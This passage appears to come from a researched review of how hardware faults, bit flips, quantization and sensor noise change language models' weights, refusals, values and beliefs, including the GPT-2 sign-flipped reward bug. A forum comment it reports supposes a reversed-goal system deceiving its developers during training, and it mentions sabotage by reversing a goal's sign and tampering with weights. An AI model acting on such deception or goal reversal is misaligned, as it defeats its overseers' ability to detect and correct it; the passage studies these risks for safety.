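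The group paired each defective machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. It fixed the order of every operation, which removed the rounding differences that normally separate two runs. All the healthy machines then produced identical results, so any deviation on a defective machine had to come from a hardware fault.

The first experiment tested single parts of the network. After each part, the software compared the results from the two machines and replaced the defective machine's numbers with the healthy machine's, so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 defective machines made errors. The worst got 2.9% of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation, while several others got fewer than one in a hundred million wrong. The errors could also be large, averaging more than 100 times the correct value on one machine at its worst moment.

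The errors also came in bursts. On two of the machines, the error rate peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting the job put a heavy load on the system. The measurement itself affected the error rate, because pausing to compare numbers kept the chips less busy. One machine that rarely made errors in this experiment made them at every step of the next experiment, which paused it less often.

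The second experiment measured the effect on a whole training step. At each step, training software adjusts the weights according to the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how the network's error would change if the weight rose slightly. Ma and colleagues compared the correct gradient g with the defective machine's gradient g′ and recorded the worst ratio over all steps,

max ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

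where the double bars stand for the length of the list, treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The worst machine reached 5.1%. After each step the software reset both machines to the same weights, so this figure excludes any build-up over time.

In the third experiment, the researchers let the errors accumulate. They trained a model with about 8 billion weights from scratch for 2,500 steps on each pair of machines. The training loss, which measures the model's error on its examples, was nearly identical on all of them, but the weights on the defective machines moved steadily further from those on the healthy machines. Developers normally watch only the loss, so they would have seen nothing unusual.

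### Different answers, similar scores

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how many answers differed from those of the model trained on a healthy machine. For comparison, they also trained a model on a healthy machine with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples. The range in the table covers only the machines that changed at least one answer and omits two models that collapsed completely.

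| Question set | Accuracy, healthy machine | Machines that changed answers | Answers changed by faults | Answers changed by new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 37.2% | 11 of 15 | 32–42% | 56.8% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 10 of 15 | 14–17% | 18.7% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 9 of 15 | 3–21% | 14.6% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 12 of 15 | 6–7% | 10.0% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 9 of 15 | 3–4% | 5.3% |
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 11 of 15 | 3–6% | 6.7% |

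Apart from the collapsed models, accuracy barely fell. On MathQA it ranged from 34 to 39% on the defective machines, compared with 37% on the healthy one. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults changed no more answers than a new seed did. This holds for five of the datasets, but on ScienceQA six of the machines changed more answers than the new seed did, and one changed 21.5%. With only one new seed for comparison, it is hard to tell whether this difference is meaningful.

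The share of changed answers was highest on MathQA, where the model got most questions wrong, and lowest on the question sets where it did well. Many of the changes on MathQA are probably guesses that came out differently. These changes are still stronger evidence of divergence than differences caused by rounding, because they come from a difference in the weights, which persists after a restart. But the experiment used only one form of each question, so its results can't distinguish a changed belief from an unstable answer.

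The same machine produced both collapsed models, which had zero accuracy on CosmosQA and RACE, but its models for the other four datasets were normal. Random guessing on CosmosQA's four-way questions would score about 25%, so the CosmosQA model had presumably stopped producing usable answers. Its loss had shot up near the end of training. On two other machines, a similar spike came earlier, and the model recovered before training ended.

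### The fault as a trigger

Ma and colleagues found that the weights on most of the defective machines drifted away from those on healthy machines at similar speeds, even though the defective machines' error rates were very different. One machine made no errors in the first 450 steps. Its weights matched the healthy ones exactly until then and moved away quickly afterwards.

Ma and colleagues explain this through the loss surface. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground, training is a walk downhill. On rough ground, two walkers a centimetre apart can end up in different valleys. The fault only moves one of them by that centimetre, and the shape of the ground determines how far apart they end up. This is why Ma and colleagues call the fault a trigger and attribute the drift mainly to the loss surface.

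The size of the fault matters little. If, for example, the gap between two copies grew by 5% at each step, a gap that started a million times smaller than another would reach any given size only about 283 steps later, because 1.05²⁸³ is roughly a million. That delay is minor in a run of thousands of steps.

The fine-tuning results fit this account. On RACE, each machine changed either none of the answers or between 6.4 and 7.0% of them, excluding the model that collapsed. The machine with the most errors in the first experiment changed 6.95% of answers, and one with almost no errors changed 6.45%. If the damage grew in proportion to the faults, these two numbers would be far apart.

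The explanation also makes hardware faults less important as a cause of drift. Any small change to the weights should have the same effect, including the rounding differences that Ma and colleagues removed. In an ordinary training run, rounding would start the drift even on perfect hardware. A silent fault would then only change which arbitrary path the training takes, unless it is large enough to cause a spike.

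Each model in this study trained entirely on one defective machine. In a large run, thousands of healthy machines contribute to the same gradient and dilute the error. With 16,384 chips in servers of eight, one server supplies 1/2,048 of the gradient, so an error of 5.1% shrinks to about 0.0025%. If the trigger account is right, an error that small can still send the weights along a different path. Dilution should offer more protection against spikes, although an enormous value can still be large after dilution.

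### Faults that fade and faults that last

Defective chips err unpredictably, so it is hard to learn from them which errors do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues instead simulated faults by altering chosen bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained small language models. They compared each run with a fault-free run from the same seed.

Bit flips measurably raised the loss only when they hit the exponent, not the mantissa or sign, and some flips of high exponent bits produced NaN. In a further experiment with exponent and sign flips, every run with faults ended with different weights from the matching fault-free run, even when the loss was the same.

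The effect also depended on the stage of the calculation. Faults in the forward pass, where the network works out its predictions, mostly caused brief spikes in the loss, which returned to its earlier level immediately. In the backward pass, where the software traces the error back through the network to obtain the gradient, faults corrupted the gradient directly and left bumps in the loss that took longer to settle. After one fault that lasted three steps, the loss stabilised slightly above its previous level.

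The loss also depended on how often faults occurred. For the smallest model, with 60 million weights, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults. It was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one every ten steps on average, and 4.33 with one every hundred. With one every thousand, it was 4.30, the same as without faults. Real faults occur less often than at the higher rates in these tests, which Altenbernd and colleagues describe as stress tests.

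Developers commonly limit the damage from a huge gradient by clipping it. If the gradient's length exceeds a cap τ, the software multiplies the gradient by τ divided by the length. This usually works, and one of the simulated faults stopped training altogether without clipping. But if the length is infinite, the factor is τ/∞ = 0, and the model learns nothing from that batch of examples. In a large cluster where machines pool their gradients, one defective chip could waste the work that thousands of others did in that step. The experiments used a single GPU, so they didn't test this.

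In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the forward pass. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier words matter for the current one. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to mix the values. The researchers flipped bits in each of these quantities during 1% of the training steps of two models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and measured both the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end.

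Faults in the values and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention, caused the loss to jump, but the effect faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys barely showed at first but left the largest difference at the end. They are hard to see because the conversion into shares keeps the output at a normal size. The shares still add up to 1, however large the error in a query. The network attends to the wrong words, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

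These runs lasted fewer than 1,000 steps after the first fault. The remaining difference might also fade in a full training run, which is many times longer.

In the backward pass, the location of a fault mattered much less than the size of the number it hit. Most gradients are tiny, and tiny numbers have more zeros among their exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is a 0, and flipping it makes the number 65,536 times larger. If the software first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now a 1, so flipping it shrinks the number by the same factor, which only removes one small contribution from the update. The software divides by 2¹⁵ before it changes the weights, so the scaling doesn't alter a fault-free update. Xia and colleagues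 use this scaling to make the backward pass more robust, although the highest exponent bit is still a 0 and remains vulnerable.

### Detection and recomputation

One way to catch a silent error in a matrix multiplication is a checksum, which compares the sum of each row of the result with the same sum found by a shorter calculation. When Ma and colleagues tried this on their defective machines, only one set off frequent alarms. Because of rounding, the two totals never match exactly, so the check has to allow some difference, and most of the silent errors were too small to exceed it. In BF16 the rounding is so coarse that healthy machines set off false alarms too. The errors may also have occurred outside the multiplications or become rarer when the extra work slowed the chips down.

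The more reliable method is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. This works best when the arithmetic is repeatable, because any difference must then come from a fault. Google's Gemini team used spare machines to replay calculations. Some developers also compare the weights held by different machines in a cluster, but Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this misses errors that enter the gradient before the machines pool their results. The machines then all receive the same wrong update, so their weights still match.

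Repeating everything doubles the amount of computation, so both groups that simulated faults looked for warning signs that take less computation to check. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor how much the weights change at each step. If the change suddenly jumps in size, the software repeats the step. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps for three sizes of model.

| Weights in the model | Without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
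|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Monitoring slowed training by about 1%, while each uncorrected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The test favoured the method because the researchers always switched the fault off during the repeated step. A permanently defective chip might make the same mistake again, in which case engineers would have to repeat the step on a different chip.

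Xia and colleagues built a system that combines several defences. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results, because faults there leave few other signs. Elsewhere it checks for numbers that grow more on one chip than on the others, and it protects the backward pass by scaling the gradients. They tested it on models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights, again with simulated faults. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, training continued normally with the defences but broke down completely without them.

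When the faults were smaller, corrupting only 10 numbers each, training finished with or without protection. The unprotected models then chose the same most likely token as the fault-free model 93 to 94% of the time. Protected models did so 99% of the time, but took 1.65 to 6.76% longer to train. Much of this improvement came from the scaling, since the monitor for unusual growth missed most of the small faults. Xia and colleagues also tried the method of Altenbernd's group on the same faults. It removed less than half of the lasting rise in loss and slowed training by 11 to 12%, compared with the 1% that Altenbernd's group had measured. This discrepancy is unexplained, and each group was testing its own method under conditions it chose.

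A model trained with undetected faults can reach the same loss as the fault-free version and still have different weights. The detector from Altenbernd's group deliberately ignores faults too small to harm training, but according to the trigger account, such faults are enough to make the weights develop differently. This is acceptable to a developer who only wants a good model, but one who needs two training runs to end with identical weights has to catch every fault.

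### Faults after training

A fault during training normally damages every copy of the finished model in the same way, because the developer copies the final weights to every server. The copies differ only from the model that healthy chips would have produced, and usually nobody has that model for comparison. Faults during inference are more likely to make copies diverge, because each fault affects only the instances that run on a particular chip.

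How long a hardware fault makes one copy of a model differ from the others depends on the fault. A transient error in one calculation may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, as rounding does, and its effect ends with the conversation unless the instance saves a note. Reloading the weights from the file repairs a flipped bit in memory. A defective chip keeps making errors after a restart, and the copy recovers only when it moves to another machine.

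Altenbernd and colleagues review several studies of faults during inference. The damage depends on the network's design, the number format and the position of the flipped bit, and fine-tuning can make a model more or less vulnerable. One of the studies found that random bit flips harmed the output of language models more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient. One proposed defence is to detect and limit unusual values inside the network while it runs.

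Radiation could become a more important cause of faults if companies build data centres in orbit, as some have proposed, because the atmosphere would no longer shield the chips. Particle strikes are transient, which makes some defences more effective. A second run of the same calculation is unlikely to suffer the same flip, and copies on separate chips will rarely fail together, so a vote between them works well. Error-correcting memory can repair isolated flips but may fail when a particle upsets several neighbouring bits at once.

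The faults that Xia and colleagues simulated were also transient, so their results give some indication of what radiation could do to a training run. They don't show how many bits would flip in a chip in orbit, which depends on the orbit, the shielding and the chip's sensitivity. Engineers have to measure that sensitivity by exposing the chip to a particle beam.

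## Can a fault change values and leave ability intact?

The hardware faults described so far either made little visible difference or made a model worse at its task. A fault that left a system as capable as before but gave it a different goal would be more dangerous. How easily that could happen depends on how the system stores its goal. A flipped bit can reverse a goal stored in a single number, but it is much less likely to reverse one that depends on billions of weights.

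### The argument from a changed sign

Suppose a hospital has a planning program that lists possible plans, predicts the result of each, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest score. Plan A would cure 1,000 patients, plan B would change nothing and plan C would harm 1,000. Their scores are 1,000, 0 and −1,000, so the program chooses A. If a fault reverses the sign of every score, C has the highest score and the program chooses it instead. Its predictions are as good as before, so it carries out C as skillfully as it would have carried out A.

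The argument depends on the program keeping its scores separate from its predictions, and on one stored sign affecting all the scores. A fault that reversed only B's score would not change the program's choice, and one that reversed only A's would make it choose B.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by when the danger arises and whether it comes from deliberate acts, mistakes, the environment or the system itself. He places hardware errors under the environment. If a system had "a single flag bit responsible for its friendly nature", a manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray could flip that bit and make the system unfriendly. Yampolskiy considers this highly unlikely but still worth guarding against. Under sabotage, he describes how hackers could reverse the sign of the formula that scores a system's success,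 so that a system built to cure cancer would try to maximise the number of cases. He gives no real case of either kind of change. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used his taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

### Keeping a goal away from its opposite

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) asks how to design a goal so that no small error turns it into its opposite. Let V be a complete and correct measure of what people value. A system that maximises V differs by one sign from a system that maximises −V, which would seek the outcomes people consider worst, including some worse than death. A developer who specified V perfectly would therefore also have specified the exact goal of the reversed system.

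An obvious remedy is to add a decoy term W to the system's original goal V, so that its full goal is U = V + W. W treats the existence of some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a certain code written on it, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of U flips, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper. This would still be a catastrophe, but the system would not be trying to bring about what people fear most.

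Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail in a system that can revise its own goals. The system would realise that the only reason anyone would have to make the papers is that W forbids them, so it would leave W out of its successor. The developer could instead choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, which would give the system a reason to keep W. But W would then need a small weight, or the system would spend all its effort preventing that event.

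Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early system information about which outcomes people would consider worse than death. A system with limited tasks doesn't need it, and its trainers can give all such outcomes the same label as death. Suppose success scores 1, no change scores 0 and every bad outcome scores −1. After a sign flip, the system would seek a bad outcome but would have no reason to prefer the worst one. It could still cause an ordinary catastrophe. To avoid that, Yudkowsky relies on preventing the error itself, much as engineers do with calculators, where one wrong sign would turn the answer to 17 + 17 into −34.

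Two readers on Arbital raised objections. One pointed out that such a system would be indifferent between a deadly outcome and a worse one. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because preferences are comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, the system has to compare that state with being in pain. The second objection applies directly to language models, which developers often train on people's comparisons between texts.

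### The reversed reward at OpenAI

The best real example of a reversed goal comes from such training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes work at OpenAI on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations at a time. The team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each continuation a score r. It then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations with high scores.

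Maximising the score alone ruins the text. When the team tried this with an automatic measure of positive tone, the model wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The full method therefore subtracts a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 100 times more likely, the penalty is β × log 100, or about 4.6β. The reward r is higher for a happy tone, while the penalty keeps the model close to ordinary English and to the topic of the passage.

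While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, and the formula suggests why. The opposite of R is −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. On the likeliest reading, the two changes to the penalty cancelled out, so that training maximised

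−r − β log(π/ρ).

The effect follows from a standard result that the paper uses. The ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β) under the intended formula, and to ρ × e^(−r/β) with the bug. Suppose β = 1 and two continuations are equally likely under the original model, a cheerful one with a score of 2 and a grim one with a score of −2. Intended training makes the cheerful one e⁴ ≈ 55 times more likely than the grim one, and the bug reverses this ratio. The text stayed fluent because the original model gives gibberish a tiny probability ρ, which keeps it rare in both cases unless its score is extreme.

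The labellers comparing texts were told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative and never to choose it. Such content therefore scored very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recounts that the developers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, would have allowed the labellers to halt the run.

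GPT-2 kept its ability to write, but its preference reversed across all kinds of passages, which is close to a change of value in the behavioural sense. The cause was a software error during training, and the chips correctly carried out the wrong instructions every time. Runs in this study used two million practice continuations, so a passing bit flip that reversed the score of one would have had almost no effect. A permanently defective chip could repeat the error, but it would have to reverse the score each time and still calculate the penalty correctly.

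The single sign also existed only in the training code. By the end of the run, the reversed preference was encoded in GPT-2's 774 million weights, and no single flip in the finished file could have undone it.

### One direction or many weights

In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, readers debated whether a more powerful system could suffer the same accident. One participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before people noticed, and said that in their experience a system with a sign error usually failed to learn at all. Another replied that the mistake had already happened at a major company and that greater care would reduce the risk only about tenfold. According to a further comment, a system with a reversed goal could deceive its developers during training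 only if it had separate modules for capabilities and goals and its capabilities came first, and developers are unlikely to build it this way.

GPT-2 falls between these cases. It had no goal module, but it had learned English before the reward training began, so the reversed reward could redirect an existing skill. Developers still commonly train language models in this order. The objection about noticing the error is stronger, because anyone who read a page of the model's output would have seen something was wrong.

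The main reason to doubt that a fault in a finished network could change its values and leave its abilities intact is that both depend on the same weights. Random damage hits weights regardless of what they do, and far more changes would make a network less capable than would give it a coherent opposite goal. Ability should therefore suffer before values change, or at least at the same time.

But some traits are more compact than this suggests. As a network processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, which together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Reward models are compact in another way, since they output their whole judgement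 as one number. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), further training on 1,000 medical or financial examples made reward models prefer harmful answers, while language models trained on the same examples remained far from preferring them.

Still, many weights together determine where the point lies, so there is no single number in memory that one bit flip could change to reverse a direction. Suppose a layer produces 2,500 numbers, each with a small error of size σ, and a direction gives them all equal weight. The point's movement along the direction is the sum of the errors divided by √2,500 = 50. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the movement is typically about σ. If they all have the same sign, the movement is 2,500σ/50 = 50σ. Random damage should therefore have little effect on a trait of this kind, but errors that all move the point the same way along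 the direction could have a large effect.

### Flipped answers

Researchers can test this on quantized models, whose weights all contain small errors because they are stored with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and uses about a quarter of the original's memory. According to Kaya, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies. Quantization is deliberate, but like a fault during training, it leaves a lasting change in the weights.

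Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantized models with their originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. If a share a of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share b goes from wrong to right, then

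change in accuracy = b − a

share of flipped answers = a + b.

With a = b = 5%, accuracy stays the same although one answer in ten has flipped.

About as many answers improve as get worse, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the gap in probability between a model's top two answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, the gap for a model with 70 billion weights averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Because the gap is smaller for wrong answers, rounding changes them more easily. In one 4-bit version of this model, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original had 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones would change. Perhaps 20 to 25 of those 53 would become correct, so accuracy would fall by a point or less.

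*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same pattern in reward models, which score two texts to decide which is better. The chance that quantization flipped a decision was close to Φ(−z), where z is the original gap between the two scores divided by the typical size of the quantization error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a tie, 16% at z = 1 and 2% at z = 2. A language model used as a judge changed 6.37% of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points, because the numbers of errors corrected and introduced were nearly equal (94 changes in one direction and 96 in the other).

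These flips persist after a restart, unlike those that occur when rounding breaks a near-tie during a calculation. Both kinds amount to a change of value only if they consistently favour one direction, and an average can hide such a pattern. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the scores behind the answers could still shift towards what the model would produce if an averaged picture replaced the real one.

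### Refusals after quantization

Researchers have tested refusal of harmful requests more directly than any other trait. Kaya gave three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights 400 prompts that disguised harmful requests. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The other two models showed no significant change. Kaya also built versions of Llama with altered rounding errors to test whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect.

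| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in harmful requests fulfilled (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | −1.3 |
| 4-bit copy | −10.3 |
| Half of the 4-bit rounding error | −5.8 |
| 4-bit rounding error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Six random errors of the same size, average | −1.1 |
| Six random errors of the same size, range | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The random versions have an average effect close to zero, as expected if random errors mostly cancel. The real rounding error has a particular pattern that happens to make this model refuse more. Another 4-bit method, AWQ, raised the rate by only 1.0 point, so two 4-bit copies of the same model differed by about 11 points in how often they complied.

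Llama's ability hardly changed by Kaya's measure, the probability that each copy gave to the original's replies to harmless prompts. That probability fell by about 4% per token in the 4-bit copy and 0.5% in the version with half the error. This is evidence against the claim that ability always suffers first, although Kaya ran no separate test of the models' skills. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same disguised style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

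The refusal direction explains only part of this. The 4-bit error moved Llama's internal state slightly towards refusal, and the reversed error moved it away. But doubling the error, which changed the behaviour most, moved the state away from refusal.

The size and direction of the change vary widely between models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refuse safe requests. On average, they refused 18.6% before quantization and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in one small model and fell by 15.2 in another. Kaya also cites *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which some methods, including 2-bit and 3-bit versions, changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3.

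Quantization can also strengthen a preference. The models in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) had acquired a hidden preference for pandas from text written by another model. When asked for their favourite animal, they gave "panda" a probability of about 55% before quantization and 64% after, while models without the hidden preference stayed near 17%.

None of these results is a reversal like the one in GPT-2. The 4-bit Llama still fulfilled about a third of the harmful requests, and the models that preferred pandas only showed a stronger preference for them. A hardware fault would resemble Kaya's random errors more than real rounding, and it would normally affect far fewer weights.

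### Stated values and bias

Answers to moral questions seem to be more stable. In *UniComp* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights scored 98.6 on a test of moral choices, and two 4-bit copies scored 98.4. A cruder kind of compression, which removed half of the weights in a fixed pattern, lowered the moral score to 79.8 and the score for recognising emotions from 91.5 to 35.5. In this case, damage severe enough to change moral choices also harmed ability, as the counter-argument predicts.

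The evidence on social bias is mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization can increase stereotyping and unfair decisions, and that stronger quantization worsens both bias and ability. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotyping at any of three model sizes, though one of its tests could have detected only a large effect.

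Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models with 11 compression methods and found that a stable overall bias score can hide large shifts in opposite directions for different social groups. A copy could then treat two groups differently from the original and still pass a test that reports only the overall score. The copy's writing might not reveal the change either. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), most quantized models departed from the original's text within the first quarter of a response but made about as many language errors as the original.

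### No documented natural case

People can deliberately change a model's answers by tampering with its weights. Scripps News reported in 2026 that security researchers had done this to alter a model's responses to medical and national security questions. A person chooses such changes, whereas natural faults occur regardless of their effect on the model's goals.

None of the studies of defective chips, simulated faults or quantization discussed so far reports a natural hardware fault that changed a model's values but left its abilities intact. This is only weak evidence that such faults don't occur, because hardly anyone has tested for them. Ma and colleagues didn't measure refusals or preferences in the models they trained on defective servers, so they could have missed a shift as large as the one in the 4-bit Llama.

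## What does noise in sensors and messages do to beliefs?

Copies with undamaged weights and identical arithmetic can still disagree because they have received different information. Suppose two copies of a program watch a pipeline for leaks. Each starts with a prior of 0.5, meaning that it gives a leak a 50% probability before it sees any evidence. Each has its own sensor, which is right 80% of the time. One sensor reads yes and the other reads no. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the first copy's revised probability, or posterior, is

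(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the second copy's is 0.2. Neither copy has made a mistake. A yes multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a no divides them by 4, so if the copies pool their readings, both return to 0.5.

With one reading each, the sensors disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. After nine independent readings each, either copy favours the wrong answer only about 2% of the time, and the two favour opposite answers about 4% of the time. More readings don't help if a sensor is stuck on yes. After ten readings from that sensor, a copy that still treats them as independent and 80% reliable will put the odds in favour of yes at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

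Different readings can also make two copies appear to have different values. Suppose both close a valve whenever they think a leak is more likely than not. The first closes it and the second leaves it open, but they would act alike if they had the same readings. To compare their values fairly, a tester therefore has to give both the same evidence.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two agents have the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors for some event, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge when both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

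In the proof, each agent's information divides the possible situations into groups. The agent knows which group it is in but can't tell the situations within that group apart. If the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set S of situations that both agents know they are in, and S is made up of whole groups for each agent. The event has probability q₁ in each of the first agent's groups within S, so its probability in S is also q₁. The same reasoning with the second agent's groups shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

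The agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, a, b, c and d. The event happens in a and d. The first agent can tell only whether the situation is in the pair a and b or the pair c and d. The second can tell only whether it is d. If the true situation is a, the first agent's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's posterior. But the second agent can't rule out c, and in c the first agent would have to allow for d, where the second agent's posterior would be 1. The second agent therefore doesn't know that the first knows its posterior, and the disagreement can persist.

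The disagreement ends if the agents announce their posteriors. When the second agent announces 1/3, both learn that the situation isn't d. The first agent then announces 1/2. In situation c it would now have announced 0, so the second agent rules out c as well, and its posterior rises to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their posteriors, revising them as they go, will agree after finitely many rounds if each agent's information divides the possibilities into a finite number of groups. The agents may repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct a case in which two agents take turns announcing 1/4, four times in total, and then both move to 3/4. Each repetition rules out situations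 in which the speaker would have given a different number.

They also prove that any finite list of alternating estimates could be the start of a perfectly rational exchange, as long as neither agent contradicts a claim of complete certainty. A few odd jumps in a log of two copies' estimates therefore aren't enough by themselves to show that the copies reason badly.

### Estimates and evidence

In the pipeline example, exchanging estimates works as well as exchanging readings, because an agent that hears a posterior of 0.8 can infer that the sensor read yes. Other estimates reveal less. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing however often they repeat their estimates. If one of them says "I rolled a six", the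 other knows at once whether the dice match. The 1982 paper shows that such cases are rare, and the review illustrates why with dice that are very slightly uneven. Each roll then leads to a slightly different estimate, from which the other person can work out the roll. This only works if the agents state their estimates to several decimal places and both know exactly how uneven the dice are, which would be hard for two language models.

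An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Aumann considers a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should assign a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail. An agent told only "2/3" therefore doesn't know how much weight to give the estimate.

Two copies may have read the same sensor without realising it. In another example from the review, a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and it is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Two people have each seen one toss land heads, so both are 90% sure that it favours heads. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence should make them about 99% sure. If they saw the same toss, they should stay at 90%. If they can't tell which happened, and both cases are equally likely, they should be about 94% sure. Copies that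 draw on one database and count every agreement as fresh evidence will all become overconfident.

The theorem still holds when agents make some errors of reasoning. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out the conditions under which such agents still cannot agree to disagree. One of these conditions is that an agent never rules out the true situation, and a copy violates it by treating a false sensor reading as certain.

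### Where the prior came from

Copies with identical weights start with something close to the same prior. Networks trained from different random seeds may not, and Aumann's theorem sets no limit on how far they can disagree. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks whether an agent can reasonably keep an unusual prior once it considers how it came to have it. He gives each agent a pre-prior q, which describes what the agent would have believed before it knew which priors it and the others would receive. The agent is "pre-rational" if

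qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

for every event E. In words, agent i's prior must be what its pre-prior becomes once it learns which priors everyone received.

Suppose a coin toss during training sets a network's prior for some event at either 0.7 or 0.3. If the network believes the toss had nothing to do with the event, its pre-prior must give the event the same probability after either result. But the condition requires that probability to be 0.7 after one result and 0.3 after the other. To be pre-rational, the network must either give up the prior it received or believe the toss was correlated with the event.

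Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors regardless of the universe's size. Each has to think that the process that formed his own prior depended on the size of the universe in a way that the other's didn't. Ordinary genetics doesn't support this, because siblings get their genes by the same random rules. Agents who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors.

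*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a forum discussion, applies the argument to an AI whose drunk programmer set how optimistic it would be. A random seed is an even clearer case, since nobody thinks it contains information about the world. But an agent has to use its existing beliefs to judge where its prior came from, and Hanson doesn't require different agents to start with the same pre-prior. Telling a trained network that its seed was random also isn't enough to make it pre-rational, because it would still have to work out which of its leanings came from the seed.

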